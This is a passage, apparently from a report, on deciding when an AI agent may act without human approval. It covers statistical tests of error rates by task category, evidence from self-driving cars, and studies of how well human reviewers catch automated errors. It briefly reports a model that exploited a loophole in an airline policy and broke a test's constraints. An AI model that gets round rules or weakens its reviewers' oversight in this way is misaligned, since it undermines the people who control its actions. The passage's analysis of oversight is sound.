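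An operator can set thresholds for task categories in a similar way. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) gave three small open models a limit of 10% wrong answers on school science questions. They set the thresholds on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, then made half of the test questions hard. Qwen3-4B exceeded the limit in 47% of trials with a single threshold, but in none with a separate threshold for each difficulty level. They defined difficulty by the model's own confidence, which exaggerates the contrast. When they used another model's confidence instead, the figures were 31% and 2%.

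A stricter version of this protection, designed to keep every group within budget at the same time, cut the share of questions that Qwen3-4B answered from 85% to 48% in a test without the extra hard questions. Separate thresholds did little for Gemma-3-4B because its confidence scores were poor to begin with. It exceeded the budget in 11% of trials with separate thresholds and 15% without them.

### Choosing between categories and confidence

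By using the agent's confidence, the shop can find its gift-card problem even if nobody thought to make gift cards a category, as long as the agent is less sure of those refunds. The agent can also handle the easy cases in a risky category. If the agent is just as sure of its gift-card mistakes as of everything else, no threshold will help, but a clerk who reads the errors can still create a category for gift cards.

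Categories are easier to inspect and enforce than confidence scores. Anyone can read a rule such as "no deletions without approval", and ordinary software can block the deletion whatever the agent outputs. A confidence score comes from the model, or from another model trained on its answers, and the operator has to recalibrate it whenever something changes. After Salem and colleagues switched to a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, a threshold meant to keep errors below 10% allowed 20%.

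Categories and confidence can work together if the category sets the most the agent may do and low confidence can only reduce it. The agent could then pay ordinary refunds alone but ask about any it was unsure of, and it could not delete a full account however confident it was. Confidence can also help decide what the user would permit. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that predicts whether a user would let an agent share a piece of personal data. The model was right 85.1% of the time overall and 94.4% of the time when its confidence was high, so an agent could act on the confident predictions and ask the user about the rest.

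Categories still need different confidence thresholds because their costs differ. The shop's limits for letting the AI act alone become 55% confidence for an order question, 97.2% for a refund and 99.89% for an average deletion. The shop could check fairly quickly whether answers given with 55% confidence are right 55% of the time. Checking the same for 99.89% confidence would take as many test cases as showing that a whole category has an error rate of 0.11%, so using confidence saves the least testing where mistakes cost the most.

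## How many trials it takes to show that a category is safe enough

Suppose the shop's agent handles 100 test deletions without a mistake. Its observed error rate is zero, which is below the 0.11% limit for deleting accounts alone. But an agent that gets 0.5% of deletions wrong would also pass all 100 tests 61% of the time, and one that gets 2% wrong would do so 13% of the time. Before granting a permission, the shop therefore needs an upper confidence bound, which is the highest error rate that is plausible given the test results.

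### The bound after a perfect test

If the agent's true error rate is p and its mistakes are independent, it gets n cases in a row right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, a rate counts as implausible if it would produce such a good result less than 5% of the time. The bound is then the value of p at which

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3.0. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

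**p ≈ 3/n**

By what statisticians call the rule of three, an AI that has made 100 deletions without a mistake could still have an error rate as high as 3%. Drug safety specialists use the rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it also works for subgroups, such as patients of the same age.

A single error raises the bound to about 4.7/n, because p now has to be high enough to make "no more than one error" a 5% event:

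(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05

With two errors the bound is about 6.3/n, and with five it is about 10.5/n.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that 95% confidence means a system with an error rate above the bound would do this well in the test at most 5% of the time. People often misread it as a 95% chance that the agent is good enough, but that chance also depends on how promising the agent was before the test.

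Many reports on language models calculate error bars with a formula based on the normal curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that this formula fails on small tests. After a perfect score, the error bars have zero width, which implies that the model never makes mistakes. In simulated tests of 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also favours for yes/no results.

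Measured accuracy can be far above the lower end of its confidence interval when a category has few test questions. *Multi-Model Synthetic Training for Mission-Critical Small Language Models* (2025) reports on a model that answers questions about ship movements. The model correctly answered all seven questions on detecting anomalies, but the Wilson interval for its accuracy runs from 64.6% to 100%.

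Bowyer and colleagues consider the exact calculation behind the rule of three too cautious for general use, but that caution is probably worth having when granting permissions. Under a one-sided Wilson bound, the agent could delete accounts alone after about 2,400 deletions without a mistake, but an agent whose error rate was exactly at the limit would pass that test 6.7% of the time, compared with 5% under the exact calculation.

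### Trials for the three shop tasks

The shop's limits for letting the agent act alone still assume $1.50 reviews that catch two thirds of errors. The exact calculation gives the number of trials needed to establish each one:

| Task | Limit | Trials needed with no errors | Trials needed with one error | Time to collect the error-free trials at normal volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order questions | 45% | 5 | 9 | Under an hour |
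| Refunds | 2.8% | 105 | 167 | 4 days |
| Deletions | 0.11% | 2,660 | 4,215 | 27 months |

The shop needs about 1.3 error-free trials for each dollar that a mistake would cost. Categories with expensive mistakes therefore need the most evidence, and they are often the rarest. The shop gets 9,000 order questions a month and only 100 deletions. (Five order questions are enough only because the 45% limit is unreasonably high. A limit of 5% would take 59.)

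These are the shortest tests that could justify the permission, and a good agent can easily fail them. The shop's agent gets 1% of refunds wrong, which is well below the limit, but it would complete 105 refunds without a mistake only 35% of the time. If the shop tested 374 refunds and allowed up to five errors, it would be equally protected against a bad agent, and its own agent would pass 83% of the time. An agent with a 0.05% error rate on deletions, less than half the limit, would still fail the 2,660-case test about three times in four.

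Long tests may also take more work than they save. If checking a test deletion takes as much work as a review, the test makes up for that work only after the agent has made 2,660 real deletions without review. At 100 deletions a month, the shop would probably switch to a new model or prompt before then and have to test again. The shop can gather evidence with less extra work from the reviews that clerks do anyway while the agent still needs approval.

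### Testing many categories

If the shop tests 20 categories and the agent's true error rate is exactly at the limit in all of them, each test has a 5% chance of wrongly granting a permission. The chance of at least one wrong permission is 64% if the tests are independent.

The simplest correction, called the Bonferroni correction, is to divide the 5% by the number of categories. Each of the 20 tests then gets 0.25%, and the overall chance of a wrong permission is at most 5%, even if the results are related. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends a version of the zero-error bound that works at any confidence level. At 0.25% the bound is about 6/n, because ln(1/0.0025) is 6.0. Refunds would then need 210 error-free trials instead of 105, and deletions about 5,320 instead of 2,660.

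Correcting for 20 categories doubles the number of trials needed in each, and correcting for 400 only triples it. An operator might reasonably skip the correction if a wrong permission in one category does limited harm and an audit sample would soon reveal it. Skipping it is harder to justify if the shop has been searching for a pass, for example by regrouping refunds until some group does well. Repeatedly rewriting the prompt and retesting also raises the chance of passing by luck. If ten versions of an agent all have error rates exactly at the limit, the chance that at least one passes its test is 40%.

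### Looking at results early

Checking the results of one test repeatedly also raises the chance of wrongly granting permission. Suppose an agent's true error rate on refunds is exactly the 2.8% limit, and the shop plans to approve it after 105 refunds without an error. The agent makes an error, so the staff extend the test to 167 refunds, which allows one error. If it makes a second, they extend the test to 222, which allows two. Each test on its own has about a 5% chance of approving the agent, but together they approve it 9.4% of the time, and further extensions would raise that figure.

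Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, measured a similar effect on leaderboards. In their simulation, six equally accurate models took the same test, and the researchers checked the ranking 200 times as the results came in. Methods with a nominal error rate of 5% produced at least one false conclusion about the ranking in 30% to 51% of runs. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this happens because an ordinary confidence interval is valid only for a number of questions chosen in advance.

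The shop could simply fix the length of the test and wait. Alternatively, it could use a sequential test, which allows for early looks. One kind schedules a few looks in advance and uses a stricter standard at each. Another kind, called anytime-valid, allows a look after every case. Khosravi and Huo explain it as a series of bets, and the same idea works for refunds:

1. An imaginary gambler starts with $1 and bets on each test case that the agent's error rate is below 2.8%.
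2. The payouts make the bet fair if the rate is exactly 2.8%, and a losing one on average if the rate is higher.
3. A gambler who expects an error rate of 1% multiplies the money by 1.0187 after each correct refund and by 0.356 after each error.
4. The shop approves the agent if the money ever reaches $20.

Jean Ville proved in 1939 that a gambler making fair or losing bets has at most a 5% chance of ever turning $1 into $20. The shop can therefore check after every refund and stop whenever it likes. Approval then takes 163 correct refunds in a row instead of 105, and each error adds about 56 more. For an agent with a true error rate of 1%, the test takes about 380 refunds on average.

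Some sequential tests are much less efficient at low error rates. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses one that stops as soon as the error rate is clearly above or below a limit. Its formula would require about 3,950 refunds without a mistake to establish the 2.8% limit, because it doesn't account for how little the results vary when errors are rare. Other methods are designed to reduce grading. *CELEUS* (2026) uses easy-to-compute estimates of a model's performance to choose which answers to check, and its guarantee holds each time someone looks at the results.

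### Failures too rare to test for

Software engineers reached the limits of this kind of testing decades ago. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses a requirement that critical computer systems on airliners have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. If an engineer starts with no reason to trust or distrust a program and then watches it run for t hours without failing, they should give even odds that it will run for another t hours without failing. To give even odds of a billion hours without failure, the engineer would first have to watch the program run without failing for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

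*Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) objects to citing its authors' earlier work for a fixed limit that applies to every system, such as one failure in 10,000 uses. What a test can establish depends on the system and on how much testing someone can do.

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the RAND Corporation, did the calculation for self-driving cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. The report gives the number of test miles needed to support three different claims:

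| Claim about the cars | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, if none occur in the test | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate known to within 20%, if it is the same as for humans | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| 20% better than human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The figure of 275 million miles again comes from the rule of three. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance, and about 500 years to cover 11 billion miles.

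*How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take* (Bishop, 2016) suggested measuring crashes instead of deaths, since seat belts and airbags would still keep many crashes from killing anyone. Measuring crashes would take about a million miles of driving. Thomas replied that the cars would have to meet the same range and frequency of conditions as human drivers. The suggestion also assumes that crashes would stay about as deadly. An agent might make fewer mistakes overall but just as many disastrous ones, so a shop that counted all wrong deletions together could miss a problem with its most valuable accounts.

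Another objection is that a hundred cars is a tiny fleet. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, quotes an exchange in which the software researcher Derek Jones calculated that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. But a large fleet can provide this evidence only after it is allowed to drive, and Strigini answered that Kalra and Paddock were asking what anyone can show before allowing cars onto the roads in large numbers.

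According to Waymo's *Safety Impact*, its taxis had driven 220.6 million miles without a human driver by March 2026, with 94% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had in the same areas. That is about 3 crashes instead of 50, which is strong evidence that the taxis have fewer of these crashes. They haven't driven the 275 million miles needed to show the same for deaths alone, and Waymo doesn't give a separate rate for deaths.

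The evidence is also much weaker for some cities than for others. In three of the five cities, Waymo had no crashes with serious injuries or deaths. Applying the rule of three to each city separately gives:

| City | Miles driven | Upper bound on serious crashes per million miles | Human rate per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 51.8 million | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 15.8 million | 0.19 | 0.17 |
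| Atlanta | 5.4 million | 0.56 | 0.23 |

Only the Los Angeles record is long enough to show by itself that the cars have fewer serious crashes than people do. Waymo (2026) estimates that human drivers would have had about 1.2 such crashes over the distance the cars drove in Atlanta. Drivers with that average would have none about 30% of the time. Bishop's approach would lead one to check crashes with any injury too, and the Atlanta cars had significantly fewer of those. A regulator considering Atlanta would surely also consider the other cities.

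### Borrowing evidence from similar categories

Zhao and colleagues calculated how evidence gathered before a test changes the number of miles required. They assumed that engineers already had some confidence that a car was 100 times safer than a human driver, perhaps from checking a simple backup system that stops the car. They then made the least favourable assumptions consistent with that belief. If the engineers were 90% confident, 69 million miles without a death would be enough to show that the car was at least as safe as a human driver, instead of 275 million. At 10% confidence, it would take 476 million.

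Partial pooling does something similar for task categories. It combines the results for one category with those for similar ones, and relies on the category's own results more as they accumulate. Suppose the shop has tested many kinds of refund, with error rates that average 1% and typically differ from that by about 0.7 percentage points. In a standard Bayesian model, this earlier experience counts as 200 extra cases with 2 errors. The estimate for a new kind of refund is then

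(errors + 2) ÷ (cases + 200)

If the agent handles 30 foreign-currency refunds without a mistake, the upper bound on its error rate is about 10% by the rule of three. Pooling lowers that bound to 2.1%, with an estimated error rate of 0.9%, so the agent could pay these refunds alone.

But the upper bound would have been 2.4% with no foreign-currency cases. Almost all the evidence comes from the other refunds, and it is useful only if foreign-currency refunds resemble them. If the agent got 9% of foreign-currency refunds wrong, as it did with gift cards, it would have a 23% chance of making no more than one mistake in 30. With so few mistakes, the pooled bound would be at most 2.7% and the shop would approve the agent for these refunds, although 30 cases could never have been enough without pooling.

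Statistics can show how much the tested categories differ, but not whether a new one belongs with them. Littlewood and Strigini raised the same difficulty about software from developers with a good record. Nobody had a convincing measure of how similar two programs were, and even ten successes out of ten would justify only 92% confidence that the next program would succeed.

Even a small doubt about whether new conditions are similar to old ones can greatly increase the testing required. Zhao and colleagues considered a car that had driven 69 million miles without a death in one city, then moved to another. If engineers were certain that it would be at least as safe there, it would need no further testing. If they were 99% sure, it would need another 19 million miles, and if they were 80% sure, another 170 million. The same figures apply to a new version of the software.

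Pooling is most reasonable for categories that differ only in ways unlikely to affect the agent's performance, such as refunds for red shirts and blue ones. The shop shouldn't use results from common, low-stakes tasks as evidence that deletions are safe. It could use pooling to decide which categories to test next, and still require a minimum number of cases from any category where a mistake would be serious.

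### Errors in the measurement

A shop with old records and enough computing power could run thousands of practice deletions in an afternoon. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2011 that cheap simulation had made very long tests feasible. With tests that long, the main doubts are about the test itself, including whether its scoring is accurate.

Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists check the marking of six physics benchmarks. On the three that drew on public sources, they examined 152 cases in which the benchmark had marked GPT-5.6-Sol wrong. Four were mistakes by the model, and the other 148 were due to errors in the question, the answer key or the grading program. One program gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the key had the same quantity written as √6P/18. On the physics part of the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam, the model's score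 rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after corrections and the removal of flawed questions.

For those benchmarks, the physicists examined only answers marked wrong, so they couldn't find wrong answers that the grader had accepted. Bad answer keys can also conceal real mistakes, because they make it easy to dismiss the last few errors as noise. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) reports that leading models still failed at some elementary arithmetic problems after questions from fifteen benchmarks were cleaned up.

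Both kinds of marking error matter more when the limit is low. If the shop's grader wrongly rejects 0.5% of correct deletions, even a perfect agent would appear to make about 13 mistakes in 2,660 trials, so someone should recheck every apparent error. Missed errors are more dangerous because they make the agent look safer than it is. The clerks who review deletions catch only two thirds of the mistakes, so if the shop relied on their records, it would need about 3,990 deletions with no reported error instead of 2,660. When a drug trial reports no side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* similarly advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them.

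Graders may also disagree about what counts as an error. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy and solved the customer's problem, but failed because it broke the test's constraints. An airline might agree with that grade, but a passenger probably wouldn't. If two of the shop's clerks graded the same refunds and disagreed on 3% of them, more trials wouldn't establish an error rate below 2.8% until the clerks agreed on a standard.

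Repeating the same cases adds less evidence than testing new ones. If the shop ran 266 old deletions ten times each, it would have 2,660 results, but the agent would tend to repeat its mistakes. If the correlation between runs of the same case were 0.5, these results would be equivalent to about 480 independent trials by a common rule of thumb, and would support a limit of 0.6% instead of 0.11%. Related questions cause the same problem. Bowyer and colleagues give the example of several questions about one passage of text, and show that ignoring the connection makes error bars too narrow.

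Finally, a model may have seen the test cases in training. Ansari and colleagues relied more on questions newly written by experts because the models could have trained on some of the public ones. If an agent had memorised the answers to half of the shop's test cases, only the other half would provide evidence, and the shop would need twice as many trials. A shop can reduce this risk by testing on recent requests that it has never published or used to adjust the prompt.

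## How well people check the cases left to them

So far the shop has assumed that its clerks catch two thirds of the agent's errors and never overturn a correct answer. Whether review is worthwhile depends on both assumptions, and the second is easy to overlook.

### Errors caught and correct answers spoiled

Let k be the share of the agent's errors that a reviewer catches, and s the share of its correct answers that the reviewer wrongly overturns. If the agent's error rate is p, the residual error rate after review is

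q = p(1 − k) + (1 − p)s

Correct answers usually far outnumber wrong ones, so overturning a small share of the correct ones (s) can cancel out the benefit of catching a large share of the wrong ones (k). The shop's agent gets 9 of 900 refunds wrong each month. If clerks reviewed all 900, caught 6 of the errors and overturned 1% of the correct refunds, they would create about 9 new errors, leaving the shop with about 12 wrong refunds instead of 9.

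The two kinds of mistake may also differ in cost. If L is the loss from an error that gets through and W is the loss from overturning a correct answer, a review that costs r is worthwhile when

**pkL > r + (1 − p)sW**

Suppose that wrongly refusing a deletion costs $20, because the customer has to ask again, while a wrong deletion still costs $2,000. Clerks could then refuse up to 26% of correct deletions before the $1.50 review stopped being worthwhile. For gift-card refunds, where the agent's error rate is 9% and either mistake costs $80, the limit is 4.5%.

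### Measuring reliance

Both k and s depend on reliance, how far a person follows the agent's answers. A clerk who always copies the agent corrects none of its errors and changes none of its right answers to wrong ones, while a clerk who ignores it makes the same mistakes as when working alone.

Counting how often people agree with a machine is a poor measure of reliance, since they may have reached the same answer without it. Researchers at Defence R&D Canada and the University of Toronto developed a better one for combat identification. Bryant (2009), in *Combat Identification (15au)*, summarises the method:

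1. The experimenters fix the share of targets that are enemies and the payoff for each outcome.
2. They calculate the response bias that would earn the most with a given aid.
3. They work out each person's actual bias from the hit rate and the false-alarm rate.
4. The gap between the two biases shows whether the person relies on the aid too much or too little.

Suppose an aid can recognise only friends, and 80% of the targets it calls "unknown" are enemies. If shooting a friend and sparing an enemy are equally bad, the best β for those targets is 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 0.25, so the soldier should shoot on fairly weak evidence. A soldier with a d′ of 2 would then make about 11 mistakes per 100 "unknown" targets. One who ignored the aid and kept β at 1, as if friends and enemies were equally common, would make 16, and one who shot at every "unknown" would make 20. But if shooting a friend were four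 times as bad as sparing an enemy, the best β would be 1. Judging whether someone relies too much on the aid therefore requires first deciding how bad each kind of mistake is.

Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) used this measure in a simulated shooting task with 24 participants and told half of them how reliable the aid was. Those participants relied on the aid more appropriately than the others, who found it difficult to work out its reliability for themselves.

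In a later experiment, Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson (2011) compared four ways of displaying the aid's reliability. They showed it either as a graphic that dimmed and degraded as reliability fell or as a proportion on a scale, and placed it either within the aid's answer or apart from it. The degrading graphic improved people's sensitivity, and putting the reliability within the answer brought their bias closer to optimal. The team planned a field test but never ran it because they couldn't find a military exercise that allowed a controlled comparison.

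People's stated trust in a machine is an unreliable guide to how they use it. In the Canadian experiments, people who trusted the aid more also relied on it more. But when the researchers changed how the aid was activated and how it presented its answers, people's trust changed while their reliance mostly stayed the same. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, had 72 students steer a simulated ship with advice from a collision-avoidance aid. The correlation between trust and following the advice was 0.45, which leaves about 80% of the variation unexplained. People may also not notice how an aid affects their own work. Monfort (2017), in *Performance, trust, and workload in an automation-aided visual search task*, ran experiments on finding and identifying vehicles and found that the kind of error an aid made affected people's performance more than their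 trust or sense of workload. So the shop can't find out how well its clerks review cases by asking them.

### When the machine answers first

In *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems*, Dzindolet et al. (2001) showed 91 students 226 slides of terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army base, and asked whether each contained a camouflaged soldier. Some students had no aid, and the others had one that was right about 90%, 75% or 60% of the time. Each slide appeared for about three quarters of a second, the aid answered "present" or "absent", and the student then took as long as necessary to decide (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001, *A Framework of Automation Use*). The students knew how accurate their aid was, and that missing a soldier was as serious as reporting one who wasn't there.

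The students' error rate was 27% when the aid was wrong and 13% when it was right, whatever the aid's overall accuracy. The researchers concluded that misuse (relying on the aid when it was wrong) was more common than disuse (ignoring it when it was right).

That is true of the rates, but a good aid is right far more often than it is wrong. Applying the two rates to each aid gives:

| Aid's accuracy | Errors per 1,000 slides if students copied the aid | Errors per 1,000 slides at the students' average rates |
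|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 144 |
| 75% | 250 | 165 |
| 60% | 400 | 186 |

With the 90% aid, 117 of the 144 errors would come from rejecting correct answers, and the students would have made fewer errors by copying the aid. As reviewers, they caught 73% of errors but rejected 13% of correct answers, so their review reduces the total only if the machine's error rate is above 15%. The calculation is rough because it applies average rates to every group, and the researchers estimated those rates from the area under a curve instead of counting mistakes. A clerk who can read an order record should also do better than a student who has glimpsed a hillside. Even so, a reviewer can catch most of a system's errors and still make the results worse by rejecting correct answers.

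In related experiments, the students saw the aid's answer only after committing to their own. At the end, they chose whether to earn cafeteria coupons for their own correct decisions or the aid's on ten random slides. In another group of students, 81% of those who had learned that the aid was far more accurate still chose their own. Dzindolet and colleagues attribute the reversal to the timing of the advice, but the task also changed from weighing advice on each slide to choosing once between two records.

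### Cadets and civilians

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, also had people answer before seeing any advice. They compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all 25 or younger with some university education. Each person had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then recommended an answer, right or wrong at random, and the person could switch.

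In the easier rounds, where people had enough information to check the AI's advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%. Those percentages include rounds in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the rates were 8.3% and 18.2%, after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and background in AI.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, and conclude that ignoring good advice was the more common mistake. But that figure seems to include everyone who already had the right answer and kept it, so it probably isn't a spoil rate. If it counted only real rejections, people would have had to reject roughly nine in ten correct recommendations, because the advice was correct in only about half of the rounds.

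The cadets' training in military decisions and AI may explain why they followed bad advice less often, but the experiment can't establish that. The cadets took part in 2025 and the public in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. The cadets were also much better at the task. They got 77% right in practice rounds, while the public got 52%, barely better than guessing. The statistical model adjusts for practice scores, but someone who can't identify an aircraft has no good way to catch an adviser's mistake.

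The cadets also switched answers more often when they read that the adviser had undergone extensive testing and training (8.5% of the time) than when they read that it was still being tested (4.6%). For the public, the figures were nearly identical (11.7% and 11.4%).

### Rare errors are easier to miss

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) cites an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when they appeared in half of the images, 16% when they appeared in a tenth, and 30% when they appeared in one in a hundred. People searching for rare targets stop looking sooner and demand more evidence before reporting one. If reviewers of an AI behaved the same way, they would catch 84 of the 100 errors in 1,000 cases at a 10% error rate, and 7 of the 10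 errors at a 1% error rate.

Granting autonomy by category changes the error rate in the cases people review. If clerks reviewed everything the shop's improved agent did, 1.9% of the cases would contain an error, mostly in answers to order questions. Once the agent handles those answers and ordinary refunds alone, the clerks are left with gift-card refunds, where errors are common (9%), and deletions, where they are rare (0.5%) but expensive. A clerk who checks all 100 deletions a month will see a wrong one about every two months.

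The cost rule therefore tends to give people some of the rarest errors to find, which are also the ones that would do the most harm. A clerk who used to find mistakes in order questions also loses that regular reminder that the agent can be wrong. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review in which Lyell and Coiera reported that people followed more bad advice from a system that was consistently accurate than from one whose accuracy varied.

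Part of the change in behaviour is reasonable, because when errors are rare, it makes sense to require stronger evidence before flagging one. For deletions, the harm from a mistake largely offsets this, but a clerk who has approved the last 150 without finding a problem may not feel that it does.

Kunar tested whether the timing of a computer's advice could help. Twenty University of Warwick students with no medical training looked for cancers in 1,000 mammograms per session, a tenth of which showed a cancer. A program marked suspicious areas with a red box. It marked 60% of the cancers correctly, put the box in the wrong place for 20% and left the other 20% unmarked. It also marked a quarter of the healthy images.

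When the boxes appeared with the image, the students missed 29% of cancers. When they searched and answered first, then saw the boxes and answered again, they missed 21%, with no significant difference in false alarms. The improvement came from images where the box was in the wrong place. Where the box was correct, the students did slightly worse when they answered first, missing 11% instead of 6%, perhaps because some stuck to their original answer.

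In another experiment, students could choose whether to see the boxes after answering. They missed 32% of cancers. They chose to see the boxes only 34% of the time, so advice that people have to ask for may go largely unused.

The participants were novices looking for copies of only four tumours, and a tenth of the images contained one, compared with fewer than one in a hundred in real screening. Training doesn't remove the problem, though. Kunar describes research by Evans and colleagues, who added a mammogram known to contain a cancer to a clinic's ordinary work and found that trained readers missed it 30% of the time.

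For deletions, the shop could hide the agent's decision until a clerk has made their own, and have the clerk look again whenever the two disagree. This would cost more than $1.50 a case. It would also work only if clerks took the disagreements seriously, which the students with the coupons might not have done.

### What an approval rate reveals

An operator can easily count how often people approve an agent's requests, but that count is a poor measure of how many errors they catch. A perfect reviewer would approve 99.5% of the shop's deletions, and one who approved everything without looking would approve 100%. In a month of 100 deletions, the two reviewers' approvals would differ by half a case on average. A 100% approval rate is more worrying for gift-card refunds, because a perfect reviewer would reject 9% of them.

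People can also keep approving out of habit after the good performance that led them to approve has ended. Dzindolet and colleagues describe experiments by Lee and Moray in which people ran a simulated orange juice plant and could switch each part between manual and automatic control. After choosing a setting, they rarely changed it during a session, even after a failure.

The shop can measure its clerks' catch rate with the method Evans and colleagues used at the clinic. Each month, it could queue three deletions it knows are wrong and have software block any that a clerk approves. After ten months it would have 30 test cases, whereas the agent would take about five years to produce 30 wrong deletions of its own. The correct deletions in the same queue would give s, provided someone rechecked the ones that clerks refused.

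The planted cases would raise the share of wrong deletions from 0.5% to about 3.4%, which would probably make the clerks more alert. The measured catch rate would then be higher than the rate in a queue without planted cases. If the shop kept planting them, the measurement would remain valid and the clerks might stay more alert.

### Telling reviewers the error rate

One response to weak review is to show clerks the agent's error rate for each category. Wang and colleagues' experiment supports this, as does the cadets' attention to whether their adviser had been tested. Dzindolet and colleagues also cite research in which people were less likely to ignore an alarm after false alarms if they had been told how trustworthy it was.

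Other results are less encouraging. The Fort Sill students who viewed slides were told near the start how accurate their aid was, yet they showed the same pattern of mistakes whether it was 60% or 90% accurate. The researchers suggest that regular feedback might have worked better.

In a second experiment, Pharmer and colleagues showed half of 56 students a confidence rating with each piece of steering advice. Students with the ratings followed the advice 75.3% of the time, compared with 72.2% for the others. When the advice was wrong, students with the ratings followed it 60.6% of the time, compared with 51.3% for the others. Neither difference was statistically significant, but there was no sign that the ratings helped students catch errors.

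The ratings weren't very informative, because they ranged only from 65% to 80%, while the advice was right 59% of the time on the hardest problems and always right on the easiest. Students followed the advice less on harder problems anyway. It is also unclear how bad the "wrong" advice was, because the ships passed further apart when students followed it than when they rejected it. The experiment is better evidence against vague ratings than against accurate error rates.

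Giving people a general warning to watch for mistakes could be worse than giving them an error rate. In another experiment in the Canadian project, 28 army reservists patrolled a simulated village and decided whether the people they met were hostile. Bryant reports that telling them to expect a threat slightly increased the share of friends and civilians they called hostile, but didn't significantly increase the share of enemies they identified. A clerk who hears only that the agent can't be trusted might similarly refuse more correct deletions without catching more wrong ones.

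An accurate error rate can also mislead clerks if they see it without the costs. A clerk who knows that 0.5% of deletions are wrong, and who treats a wrong deletion and a wrong refusal as equally bad, should object only to a warning sign that is at least 199 times as common in wrong deletions as in correct ones. If a wrong deletion costs $2,000 and a wrong refusal costs $20, a sign that is twice as common is enough. The shop should therefore tell clerks the cost of each mistake along with the agent's error rate, and preferably which signs have accompanied the agent's past mistakes.

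### Counting review at its measured value

The other response is to stop treating weak review as a safeguard. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita warn that over-reliance can erode a user's ability to control an AI system, and they trace the problem to the technical design and the organisation as well as the user. On this view, the shop would need to know what share of wrong deletions its reviewers catch before treating human approval of every deletion as protection.

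The shop can both show clerks the error rate and measure their catch rate, but the case for measuring is stronger. Showing clerks the error rate takes little effort and may help, though experiments have produced different estimates of how much. Measuring the catch rate shows whether it has helped, and protects the shop if it hasn't. Weak review can still be worth paying for, so the shop should count it at its measured value instead of dismissing it.

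For deletions, the agent acting alone costs an average of $10 a case, and the shop's staff cost $8 if they do the whole job. Having clerks review the agent's deletions adds $1.50 a case. If the clerks refuse almost no correct deletions, the agent with review costs less than the agent alone when they catch more than 15% of its errors, and less than the staff when they catch more than 35%. The second threshold rises to 45% if the clerks also refuse one correct deletion in twenty. At a catch rate of 25%, adding review would therefore save money, but the shop should still take deletions away from the agent because its staff would do them for less.

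Thirty planted cases could be enough to decide whether the agent should keep preparing deletions for approval. If the clerks caught 20, the 95% Wilson interval for their catch rate would be 49% to 81%, and the agent could continue doing so. If they caught 12, the interval would be 25% to 58%, and the staff should do the deletions themselves until a longer test or a better form of review resolved the question.

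## What happens when deployment differs from the test

A measured error rate describes a system under the conditions of its test, and a small change in those conditions can make the rate useless. Bryant and Smith found this in a second experiment at their simulated checkpoint. Volunteers again used a hand-held map that marked friendly soldiers with blue dots, but for part of the session the map ran ten seconds behind.

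Each volunteer did four blocks of trials. The map was live in the first and last blocks and lagged in the second and third, and the volunteers were warned about the lag only for the third. They shot more than 90% of enemies in every block, but they shot far more friends when the map lagged, and the warning made no measurable difference. The rates appear only in a chart, but the significance tests imply that the lag raised the rate of shooting friends by roughly 18 percentage points.

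When a friendly soldier moved, his dot stayed behind, so his new position looked empty on the map. With the live map, an unmarked soldier had always been an enemy, and the volunteers presumably kept treating unmarked soldiers that way. They became much more biased towards shooting. In Kogler's live-fire study, soldiers similarly shot at more friends with the less reliable aid but did not miss more threats.

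More false alarms at the same hit rate should lower sensitivity (d′), but it did not change significantly, probably because the measure was too noisy to show a modest drop. The warned block also came straight after the unwarned one, so volunteers may have carried over a habit. Fatigue can't explain the result, because performance recovered when the live map came back.

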